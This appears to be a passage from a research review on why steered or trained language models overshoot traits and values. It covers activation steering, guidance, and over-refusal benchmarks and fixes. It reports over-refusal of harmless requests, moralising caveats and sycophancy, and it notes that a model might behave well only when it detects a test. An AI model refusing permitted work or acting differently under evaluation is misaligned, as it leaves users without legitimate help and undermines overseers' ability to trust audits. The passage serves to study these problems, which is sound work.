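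This filter accepts both an answer that scores 55 and one that scores 100, so the method doesn't set how much altruism a steering strength of 1 represents. If most of the altruistic answers are extreme, the contrast already includes some exaggeration.

### When the clusters aren't round

Real activations rarely form round clusters, so the best direction for detecting a trait usually differs from the difference between the averages. Suppose exclamation marks signal both enthusiasm and informality. A good detector of enthusiasm would count exclamation marks and subtract something for informality. Making a text more formal would then raise its score without making it more enthusiastic.

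*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a range of directions between the best detector and the difference of averages. It compared them at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detection was. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result may not hold for every style or persona. Still, it suggests that steering doesn't simply push a model towards whatever is easiest to recognise.

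*WAQS* (2026) shows that moving every activation by the same vector can also leave many of them far from the target cluster if the two clusters have different shapes. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposed following a curved path instead. On artificial data with strong curvature, this kept activations about three times closer to the data than straight steering did. An activation far from those of normal text might produce an exaggerated trait, but it might just as well produce nonsense.

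### A few words take over

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what steering does to a model's choice of words. They used a simplified model that predicts its training data perfectly. In that model, steering makes a token's probability proportional to

p(token) × r^α

where p is the probability before steering, and r is how many times more likely the token is after text with the trait than after text without it. This is the unbounded tilt formula again, applied one token at a time.

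Suppose a model has to complete "I feel" with one of three words. The column for a strength of 1 shows how often joyful writers use each word.

| Next word | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 90% | 30% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| happy | 9% | 50% | 16% | 1% |
| ecstatic | 1% | 20% | 84% | 99% |

"Happy" is the most common choice in joyful writing, but strong steering towards joy favours "ecstatic", because it is 20 times as common in joyful writing as elsewhere. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that this pattern is general in their model. As steering gets stronger, most tokens become more likely up to some strength and then less likely, while those with the highest ratio of frequency in the target text to frequency elsewhere keep becoming more likely.

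Eleven real language models showed similar curves. At an extreme steering strength of 200, the most likely words were not always intense: they included "ecstatic" for joy and "murderous" for evil, but also "okay" and "probably" for apathy. Sometimes punctuation became most likely instead, and the text became incoherent. With enough steering, the prompt no longer affects the next word.

Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small strengths, the damage grows with the square of α, so doubling α roughly quadruples the damage. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong steering sometimes reduced performance about as much as halving the model's training compute would.

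### Stronger, exaggerated or broken?

A rising trait score shows that a model expresses the trait more strongly. To show overshoot, researchers also need a reference level to compare the score with, since an enthusiasm score of 90 out of 100 might suit a game-show host but not a doctor. Breakdown is a separate problem in which the text repeats itself, ignores the question or stops making sense.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured how strongly a steered model expressed each trait and how much its output broke down, but not whether it overshot. They made persona vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and tried steering strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance dropped throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style,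 benefited from stronger steering.

The table compares average scores with those from simply prompting the same model.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. The ranking of behaviours is less certain than this overall drop in coherence and relevance, because when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, personality traits peaked lower than personas, the reverse of the order in the table.

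Broken text scores low on almost any trait, so the fall in trait scores at high steering strengths isn't evidence against exaggeration. The rise at lower strengths doesn't prove exaggeration, but Bas and Novak warn that their judge, GPT-4.1, may score caricatures higher than subtle, realistic answers. If so, the strength with the highest trait score could already be too high.

Bas and Novak also found almost no correlation (−0.05) between a vector's success and the gap between its positive and negative examples. Developers may therefore gain little from asking for pairs of starkly different examples. More examples did help for a vegan persona, where vectors made from larger datasets allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

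Studies that stop earlier or exclude broken text find only the rising part of the curve. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that trait scores from three judges rose steadily between strengths of −1 and 2, then reached the top of the scale. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) also reports a steady rise, after excluding every setting that raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by more than 50%. Users can therefore turn a trait up or down, but they still don't know which setting gives the right degree.

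Researchers can compare methods more fairly by holding text quality constant. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares trait scores at the strength where each method's coherence is 80 out of 100. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), steering only the attention heads most closely linked to a humorous persona kept the text more coherent at a given level of humour. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information between tokens.) Some of the loss of coherence therefore comes from how the vector is applied, which may also partly explain why steered models were less coherent than trained characters.

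### Words that outrun actions

In a game where the model could share $100 with another player, Sun and Zhang's altruism vector raised its average gift from $15 without steering to as much as $55 at a strength of 3. The model also went from almost never using the word "kind" to using it about once per answer. Sun and Zhang didn't compare the gifts with those of people, so the result shows that steering increased altruism, but not whether it overshot.

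In another game, the model had to compensate a player for an earlier loss. As steering strength rose from 0 to 5, the judge's altruism ratings tripled, but the amount offered rose by only half. The gap between words and actions was even wider with a vector for forgiveness. After a betrayal, the steered model wrote at length about rebuilding trust but risked less money on the other player. In these games, steering exaggerated how the model talked about the trait relative to how it acted.

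At high steering strengths, the model's language became grandiose, its stated reasons no longer matched its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Exaggeration and breakdown can therefore occur together, and a single trait score can't distinguish them.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) collected activations from models playing hundreds of roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and computed the direction from the average role to the model's default assistant. When they steered models away from the assistant along this direction, they found a more theatrical kind of exaggeration.

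When told to act as a debugger, the unsteered Qwen 3 32B gave its name as Qwen. With some steering, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With more, it called itself C-17 and prayed to "the god of the code". Llama and Gemma models also became mystical and poetic under the strongest steering. The prompt hadn't asked for any of this. Like a caricature of a face, steering exaggerated the features that set the collection of roles apart from an assistant, and theatrical characters are part of that difference.

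Lu and colleagues also limited how far a model could move from its default, using a threshold based on its typical activations. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to get around safety training, without lowering overall performance on four tests of general ability. Changing a model's activations therefore doesn't have to make it less capable if the change only prevents unusual extremes.

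With some vectors, the text breaks down before any exaggeration is visible. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* fitted directions to the graded personality scores of 406 fictional characters instead of to pairs of opposites. Using graded examples did not by itself make the degree of a trait easy to control. Strengths above 0.4 produced gibberish, while lower strengths had little effect on open-ended writing. When the model had to choose statements that described it, its choices changed in uneven steps.

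### Which traits can steering amplify?

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested persona vectors for 53 traits in two models, at strengths up to 2.5. They sorted the traits by their scores without steering and by how much the scores rose at full strength:

- *Natural* traits scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points.
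- *Steerable* traits started below 70 and gained at least 10 points.
- *Intractable* traits started below 70 and gained little, or the model wouldn't provide usable examples.

Qwen3-8B had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and one intractable one. The larger gpt-oss-20b had 29 natural, 18 steerable and five intractable traits. It also refused to write any examples of evil, so the standard recipe couldn't produce a vector for that trait. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models.

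Hyperbole was the most steerable trait in both models. Impoliteness and hallucination also ranked near the top in Qwen, as did sycophancy and excessive validation in gpt-oss. These results fit the idea that steering favours exaggerated styles, but a simpler explanation is that styles assistants normally avoid start with low scores and have more room to rise. A trait that already scores 85 can rise by only 15 points. A model that becomes hyperbolic when steered towards hyperbole is also doing what the user wanted, so this result alone doesn't show overshoot.

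A better test would steer a model towards empathy and check whether excessive validation rises too. Zeng and colleagues included both traits, but scored each vector only on its own trait. They also asked a psychologist which of 17 traits were desirable in a clinician. The psychologist approved of an exploratory stance only in moderation, but a score from "absent" to "strong" can't show whether a model has too much of it.

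### Guidance for text

Developers can apply a similar push directly to a language model's word probabilities. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted the guidance used in image generators. For each possible next token, they calculated

log p(token) + γ × [ log p(token | instruction) − log p(token) ]

where γ is the guidance strength. The results become probabilities again after rescaling. With the instruction "be joyful", this would give exactly the percentages in the earlier table, and at high strengths "ecstatic" would again replace "happy".

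Sanchez and colleagues tested models that are now very old, but their experiment included human judges. They gave a chatbot instructions such as "write a sad response" and compared guided answers with ordinary ones. For contrast, they used the chatbot's default instruction rather than no instruction, so guidance amplified whatever distinguished the new instruction from the default. At a strength of 3, people preferred the guided answer 75% of the time for following the instruction, and it was no less relevant to the user's question. Relevance fell at strengths of 4 and above.

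In one published example, the prompt asked for an enthusiastic explanation of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The ordinary model gave a dry summary. The guided model, at a strength of 5, began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" and described the company as "essentially hacking people's brains". Its style is closer to the instruction, though the claim about brains is overblown. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance improved instruction-following and, at higher strengths, made answers less relevant. They didn't assess whether answers were too enthusiastic or too sad, so their experiment can't show how often guidance exaggerates a style.

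Guidance improved general ability in some cases and reduced it in others. At a strength of 1.5, it raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on a word-prediction test from 73.6% to 81.3%. On programming problems, the smallest model tested solved 11.0% without guidance, 11.8% at a strength of 1.1 and 8.6% at a strength of 2. Guidance also made word choice less varied.

Later work extends the method. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the formula to models that produce text by removing noise, as image generators do. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds a safeguard from *contrastive decoding*, a related method that favours words that a strong model gives a much higher probability than a weak one does. The safeguard excludes any word that is too improbable under the ordinary prompt, however strongly that word indicates the instruction.

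In the joy example, suppose that "rapturous" has a probability of 0.1% with the instruction and 0.0001% without it. At a guidance strength of 5, the model would almost always choose it. The most likely word with the instruction is "happy", at 50%, so a rule that a word must be at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one would exclude "rapturous". But "ecstatic", at 20%, would pass, and the model would still choose it 99% of the time.

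## When does a model express a value too strongly?

Unlike a style such as joyfulness, which is visible in any text that has it, a value is a tendency to choose one thing over another. It affects an answer only when there is a choice to make, so an honest answer doesn't have to mention honesty. A model that values privacy should refuse to help a man find the new address of an ex-wife who is hiding from him. If the same man asks how long to roast potatoes, the model should just tell him, and nobody could infer from the answer that it values privacy.

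Most answers should therefore not visibly express the value at all. A model can express a value too strongly by lecturing about it or adding needless caveats, or by acting on it when nothing is at stake, such as by refusing a harmless request.

### Looking for the value in every answer

Suppose a developer uses a distinguishability objective to train a model to value privacy. An observer reads one answer and estimates the probability that the model's instructions mentioned privacy. The only alternative is that they didn't. A user asks for an invitation to a street party, and the model could respond in three ways (the probabilities are invented):

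| Answer | Observer's probability of "privacy" |
|---|---|
| The invitation | 0.50 |
| The invitation and a reminder not to share guests' addresses | 0.90 |
| A refusal to handle the neighbours' names | 0.99 |

The plain invitation is the best answer but earns the lowest reward, because a model without the instruction would have written the same thing.

Saturation protects much less against exaggeration here than it does with a style, because the reward levels off only after the model expresses the value too strongly. In the earlier two-class example, tripling the human level of formality raised the logarithm of the classifier's probability by only 0.12, whereas the needless reminder raises it by 0.59.

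Judges can make the same mistake when they compare finished models. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, Qwen 2.5 7B scored higher on the goodness constitution when its prompt told it to be misaligned than when it had no such prompt. The paper's explanation is that the model looked better because it refused to become misaligned. Without that prompt, the same model had no such instruction to refuse.

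### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the best-measured way of expressing a value too strongly, because refusals are easier to count than moral lectures. A model over-refuses when it rejects a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). In 2023, Röttger and colleagues introduced XSTest, a test for what they called "exaggerated safety behaviours". It contains 250 handwritten requests that look dangerous but are safe, along with harmful ones for comparison.

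XSTest is now mostly of historical interest for the best models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on ten public collections of requests in August 2026. The classic over-refusal tests were close to saturated, so it is hard to tell current models apart by their scores.

Some models still over-refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the benign prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42%. Under four other framings, the rates ranged from 83% to 100% for Opus and from 42% to 62% for Sonnet. The test used only twelve benign prompts, each repeated five times, which is too few to estimate how often the models refuse biologists in general. Some providers also block requests with a separate classifier, and those blocks aren't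 evidence about the model's own values.

Low refusal rates don't prove good judgement either. On the full set of prompts, not all of them benign, DeepSeek R1 refused nothing, and Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6%. One of the other framings raised Nova Pro's rate to 87%. Refusals that depend that heavily on framing probably aren't based on the risk of each request.

A developer might also accept many needless refusals on purpose. Suppose that helping with a harmful request is L times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and p is the probability that a request is harmful. If the model can only answer or refuse, it should refuse when

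p > 1 / (1 + L)

Suppose answering a harmful request is L times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If L is 4, the model should refuse requests that are more than 20% likely to be harmful. If L is 999, as it might be for questions about dangerous viruses, the threshold is 0.1%. At that threshold, most of the requests the model refuses could be harmless even if it hasn't overshot. To show overshoot, a researcher has to argue that the model overestimated the probability of harm or that the developer set L too high.

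Lectures and caveats are harder to detect in the figures than refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measured over-refusal with 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from the newer OR-Bench. A classifier labelled each response a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. A full answer followed by a lecture would presumably count as a direct answer.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training that rewards helpful answers to harmless prompts. It includes a finer scale, from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a response that refuses even safe related requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation. A refusal that moralises gets the worst score, but the scale has no level for a response that moralises while helping.

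### Training on a coarse contrast

Much of this overshoot could come from training data in which every request is either plainly harmful or plainly ordinary. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the problem in three small base models by fine-tuning each on 20,000 ordinary requests with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. A model could fit such data almost perfectly by refusing any request that contains a word like "kill".

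After this training, the two larger models handled more than 90% of harmful requests safely, and the smallest handled 72% safely. But the three models refused between 21% and 34% of XSTest's safe requests. During training, the probability of a stock refusal reached about 10% even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

Lu and colleagues attribute this to the way training on one request affects the model's response to others. When a model learns to refuse request A, its probability of refusing request B rises roughly in proportion to how similarly it processes the two. They measured this similarity by comparing the changes that training on each request would make to the model's weights. Harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes were highly similar, and ordinary fine-tuning left that similarity almost unchanged, so learning to refuse the harmful requests still made the model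 more likely to refuse the harmless ones.

The theory predicts that near neighbours in the contrast set should limit overshoot. Lu and colleagues supplied them in two ways. In one, they added XSTest's safe requests, with helpful answers, to the fine-tuning data. In the other, they used the same requests in an extra stage before fine-tuning, which trained the model's middle layers to represent harmful requests and harmless lookalikes differently. The table shows how often the models refused harmless requests, averaged over four tests not used in training.

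| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and harmful requests | 22.5% | 28.0% | 18.3% |
| The same data plus lookalikes | 22.5% | 22.5% | 18.3% |
| Extra stage, then the original data | 11.8% | 12.0% | 8.5% |

Adding lookalikes (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) to the training data made no difference on average in two of the three models. There may have been too few of them, since the 250 requests made up only about 1% of the data. The models still refused between 16% and 26% of the XSTest requests they had just been trained to answer.

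The extra stage cut needless refusals by about half or more without making the models generally more compliant. Safe handling of harmful requests rose from 72% to 81% in the smallest model and fell by only one or two percentage points in the others. Quality fell somewhat. A judge preferred the two larger models' answers to those of the original fine-tuned versions only about 46% of the time, and some scores on knowledge tests fell.

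Steering was less reliable. SCANS, which adjusts a refusal vector while the model writes, also reduced needless refusals in all three models, but the share of harmful requests handled safely fell from 72% to 65% in the smallest model and from 93% to 88% in Llama.

These results support the prediction about near contrasts, but they don't isolate the effect of the lookalikes' closeness to harmful requests. Repeating the extra stage with ordinary requests in place of the lookalikes would test this. The labels are also debatable. Lu and colleagues class a request about "terminating people I don't like" as toxic, but it could come from a manager asking about firing staff.

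The experiments also show that coarse examples can cause over-refusal without any reward for making caution recognisable, since the fine-tuning used plain imitation, a matching objective. SAMI's near-refusal to discuss lock-picking could therefore be due as much to its crude pairs of principles as to its loss.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI has tried to discourage this kind of overshoot in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, it preferred to make as many instructions as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic" (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly allows swearing, which is discouraged by default.

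The company reorganised the Spec a year later. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that firm limits now apply only where people need protection. Models may take a side when a user asks them to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that style should depend more on users' preferences, and that new principles cover social norms and helping users reach their own decisions.

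*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgement, "risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't act as if they had already decided not to send it. This gives a rough upper limit on lecturing, since the model may raise a concern but should leave the choice to the user.

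OpenAI has explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result. On this view, a model would be overstepping if it refused a lawful request because it thought society would be better off, even if its concern was sincere.

The same update dropped or cut back guidance on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, as part of what OpenAI called retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire." If a value can guide a model without showing in its prose, he has a point, because removing a value is a bigger change than removing a tone of voice. But a developer who trains a model on an instruction to love humanity may well get the tone without the value.

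Anthropic relies more on explanation. In announcing its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic describes it as a holistic document that sets out its vision for Claude's values and behaviour, and argues that explaining its intentions thoroughly makes good values more likely. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. In principle, reasons should help a model judge how strongly to express a value. For example, a reason for protecting privacy also indicates when privacy isn't at stake, which the words "value privacy" alone do not.

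Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

OpenAI has also measured how well its models comply with a version of its Model Spec that predates the October 2026 one. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84% and 87%. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so it may have favoured its own answers. The scores cover everything from honesty to formatting, so they don't measure how often a model lectures.

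### The case for visible values

Some people would rather have a model that states its values openly, even if it is preachy and irritating, because its users then know what those values are. Suppose a woman asks whether to move her father into a care home, and the model places great weight on family duty. It could mention only the facts that favour keeping him at home, in neutral prose. If it told her that it gave weight to family duty, she could discount its advice accordingly.

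If models express a value only faintly, auditors may also fail to notice when a model lacks it. A model that values privacy and one that doesn't will give the same answer to a question about cooking potatoes. If neither ever mentions privacy, an auditor who reads a thousand ordinary conversations may not be able to tell them apart. The difference could first appear when somebody asks for an ex-wife's address.

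Developers want some kinds of visibility too. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Spec requires models to make their actions legible to the people who oversee them. Models should also report signs of misalignment and any disagreements with decisions. A model that withheld its objections out of politeness would undermine this oversight.

The care-home case supports having a model disclose a value only when that value has changed its answer. The model should say so if family duty affected which facts it chose, or if concern for privacy led it to leave something out. This doesn't require it to mention privacy in a party invitation.

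A model's remarks about its own values are poor evidence for an auditor, because the model can make them regardless of how it would act when those values mattered. *Side Effects of Character Training* cites earlier studies in which models' self-reported values differed drastically from those shown in their behaviour. Prompting models to be agreeable likewise changed their self-reports but not their behaviour.

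### Identifying a value over many situations

An auditor can instead look for the value in situations where it should make a difference. Suppose a model that holds the value acts on it in 95% of such situations, and a model that doesn't hold it acts the same way in 50%. Each time the model acts this way, the odds that it holds the value increase by a factor of 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. If the auditor starts with even odds, ten such actions in a row raise them to about 613 to 1. If the model acts this way in only nine of the ten situations, the odds are still about 32 to 1. The model never has to mention the value.

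Guo and Wolfe's evaluation takes roughly this approach. They divided the Spec into 225 focus areas and wrote 596 short conversations, each designed to make one clause matter. In one, the developer's instructions limit a bot to a single haiku per response, and a user asks for three. The model passes only if it writes one. This tests whether the model puts the developer's instruction first, and saying that it respects developers would not help it pass.

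The evaluation covers many focus areas but has fewer than three conversations per area. Under the assumptions above, three passes out of three would raise the odds only to about 7 to 1. Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution view", and they used simple everyday scenarios instead of adversarial ones.

Varying the prompt can show how firmly a model holds a value, which a single answer can't. *Side Effects of Character Training* tested Qwen models trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned, giving each one loving, sarcastic and misaligned prompts. Training accounted for 95% of the variation in how loving the answers were, and the prompt for 5%. For misalignment, the prompt accounted for 57%, and a loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's bad behaviour.

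The odds calculation treats the situations as independent, but ten variations on one dilemma may provide little more evidence than a single version. A model might also detect when it is being tested and behave well only then. Expressing values visibly doesn't solve that problem, since such a model could also add the expected caveats.

A training reward could also be based on many answers, with the observer reading perhaps fifty responses to varied requests before guessing which value the model was told to hold. Plain answers about potatoes would then not lower the reward, as long as enough of the other requests tested the value. However, a single sermon about the value could still give it away, and the reward would not penalize the sermon. To discourage this, the developer could add an instruction to the contrast set that asks the model to hold the same value and talk about it often. An observer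 who read the sermon would then choose that instruction, and the model would lose reward.

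## How can the right degree be measured and trained?

To show that a model overshoots, researchers need a scale for the trait, a reference degree on that scale and a reliable way to place each answer on it. Most of the experiments described so far lacked at least one of these. Rewriting tasks are easier to start with because simple formulas can measure some qualities of a text.

### Wrong amounts and side effects

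Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, describe each text as a point in a space with one axis per attribute. They used a formula to measure each of four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The formula for reading difficulty uses sentence length and syllables per word. They rescaled the attributes so that nearly all the texts they had collected fell between 0 and 1.

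A request then corresponds to a target point. Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read but no more formal:

| | Reading difficulty | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Target | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model's rewrite | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The straight-line distance between the target and the rewrite is the *steering error*, here √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. It has two components, which Chang and colleagues scale separately:

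miscalibration = error along the requested direction / requested movement

side effects = movement at right angles to the requested direction / total movement

The user asked for reading difficulty to move by 0.3, and it moved by 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. The rewrite was also 0.3 more formal than the original. Its total movement was √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5, so side effects are 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

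Miscalibration is measured the same way for overshoot and undershoot. A rewrite with a reading difficulty of 0.5 would also score 0.33, so a high average miscalibration doesn't show that a model exaggerates.

Chang and colleagues tested models on 2,048 requests to rewrite news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and plot summaries. In the prompts, "slightly" meant a change of less than 0.2 and "much" meant a change of more than 0.5. Larger models came closer to the requested amount. Median miscalibration was 0.67 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 0.46 for the version with 70 billion.

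Side effects hardly shrank as models got larger. Even the best Llama 3 model had a median of 0.72, meaning that a typical rewrite changed the text about as much in unrequested ways as in the requested ones. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen showed the same pattern. All these models are now well over a year old, so current models may do better.

Some side effects followed familiar associations. When a prompt asked only for more difficult text, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal too. Its steering error was 0.40 when a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.54 when it changed them in opposite directions. A user who asks for one quality may therefore also get others that usually accompany it, much as simulated partisans linked issues that real voters treat separately.

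More explicit prompts cut the miscalibration of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.67 to 0.44 but left severe side effects. The best of four attempts by the same model had a lower median error (0.40) than a single attempt by GPT-4.1 (0.43). The small model could therefore produce suitable rewrites, but rarely did so on the first try.

### Rewarding closeness to the target

Chang and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. The reward therefore peaks at the requested level and falls on both sides. To keep the experiment simple, they used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them. The table shows averages for texts that the model hadn't seen in training.

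| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.39 | 1.46 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

A model that returned every text unchanged would have a miscalibration of 1. The untrained model had a miscalibration close to 1 and copied 13% of the texts word for word, so it probably undershot more often than it overshot. Training on the full error ended the copying and cut miscalibration by about 70%, with little change in side effects.

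The partial rewards did much worse. Training on miscalibration alone more than doubled the side effects. Training on side effects alone left the requested attribute further from its target, on average, than if the model had done nothing.

Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both attributes at once, which its training had not included. Before training, side effects averaged 0.33 for changes in opposite directions and 0.22 for changes in the same direction. After training, both averages were about 0.32. Chang and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as better independent control, but it closed mainly because side effects increased for the easier, same-direction requests.

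This experiment shows that training can teach a language model to produce a trait to a requested degree. It is much less clear whether the same reward would work for sarcasm or kindness, because no simple formula measures them. Even with reading difficulty, a model could learn to satisfy the formula just by running sentences together.

### Persona Dosing

For personality traits, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, leave the language model's weights alone and calibrate a form of steering instead. Their method has four steps:

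1. A small network, the *controller*, learns to shift the model's activations so that its answers show a described trait, such as sycophancy. A number called the flow time sets how far they shift. The training examples are answers that scored at least 50 out of 100 for the trait, and training pairs them with random flow times. The controller therefore never learns which flow time goes with which degree.
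2. The model answers ten questions at 13 flow times between 0 and 3. GPT-4.1-mini scores the answers for the trait.
3. *Isotonic regression* fits a curve that never falls. Where a longer flow time happens to give a lower score, it replaces the scores that are out of order with their average. Straight lines join the resulting points.
4. To produce a requested score, the method reads the curve backwards and takes the shortest flow time that reaches it.

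Suppose the average scores at flow times of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 are 10, 30, 26 and 70. The scores 30 and 26 are out of order, so both become their average, 28. The line from 28 to 70 crosses 60 at a flow time of about 1.88, so a request for 60 uses that setting.

Jin and colleagues requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for seven traits and tested the settings on ten new questions. The errors in the table cover only requests within the curve's range. An answer set counts as coherent if its average coherence score is at least 75 out of 100.

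| Model | Average error | Requests within range | Within range and coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1 points | 22 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.2 points | 20 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.7 points | 14 of 28 | 13 of 28 |

The method did not tend to overshoot. Of the 56 results, 26 were above the requested score and 30 below. The worst misses were nearly 19 points. Qwen, for example, scored 61 for hallucination when the requested score was 80.

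Some targets were too low or too high for the controller to reach. It can only add to a trait, so it couldn't make the models less optimistic than they already were, and each model could reach only one of the four optimism targets. None of the models could reach 80 for evil, and Gemma couldn't reach any hallucination target.

Coherence was also hard to guarantee. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues chose the strongest setting that kept coherence at 75 or more on the calibration questions, but on new questions it fell below 75 for two of the three main traits in Llama and one in Qwen.

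The accuracy may come more from the calibration than from the new controller. Jin and colleagues calibrated ordinary steering vectors in the same way and compared the two methods on 17 requests to Llama. When three other models were used as judges, there was no significant difference in how closely the methods hit their targets, though the controller's answers scored 12 to 16 points higher for coherence.

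A calibration curve applies only to the trait and model for which researchers measured it. A requested sycophancy score of 40 required a flow time of 0.38 in Llama and 1.11 in Qwen. After researchers trained Qwen's controller further, the setting for a score of 60 dropped from 1.49 to 0.87.

The requested score is also an average over many answers. In one published example, the requested score was 40, but Llama replied "I couldn't agree more with your insightful observation" and scored 83. A model that alternates between neutral and fawning answers could average 40 without ever being mildly sycophantic.

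### Can a judge model grade degree?

Persona Dosing measures error as the distance between the requested trait level and the score given by a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini. If readers would give 80 to answers that the judge scores at 60, then every request for 60 will produce an answer that readers find too strong, even if the reported error is small.

Many checks on judges can't detect such a problem. For *Steering at the Source*, people picked which of two texts showed more of a trait. The judge had given one text more than 80 points and the other between 10 and 30. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used pairs with one score below 20 and the other above 70. A judge can pass these tests and still be far off in the middle of the scale.

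*PERSONA* reports a stricter check, which used 200 responses chosen to cover the whole range and found an average correlation of 0.91 between GPT-4.1-mini's scores and those of three experts. But a correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that always scored 20 points too high would still correlate perfectly with people.

Instructions to a judge can also confuse how strong a trait is with how certain the judge is that it is present. In *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), the judge rated attributes from 0 to 10, where 10 meant "unquestionably present", so a mild but unmistakable joke would score 10 for humour.

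In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items. The study used a measure of absolute agreement that has a maximum of 1 and falls when a judge is consistently too generous or too strict. On a scale from 0 to 5, agreement between the two groups' average scores was 0.86 for toxicity, but only 0.58 for the quality of summaries and 0.52 for chatbot answers. For summaries, the correlation was fairly high despite poor absolute agreement. The choice of scale mattered less overall, with agreement of 0.85 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.81 from 0 to 10 and 0.84 from 0 to 100. None of the tasks involved personality, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now old.

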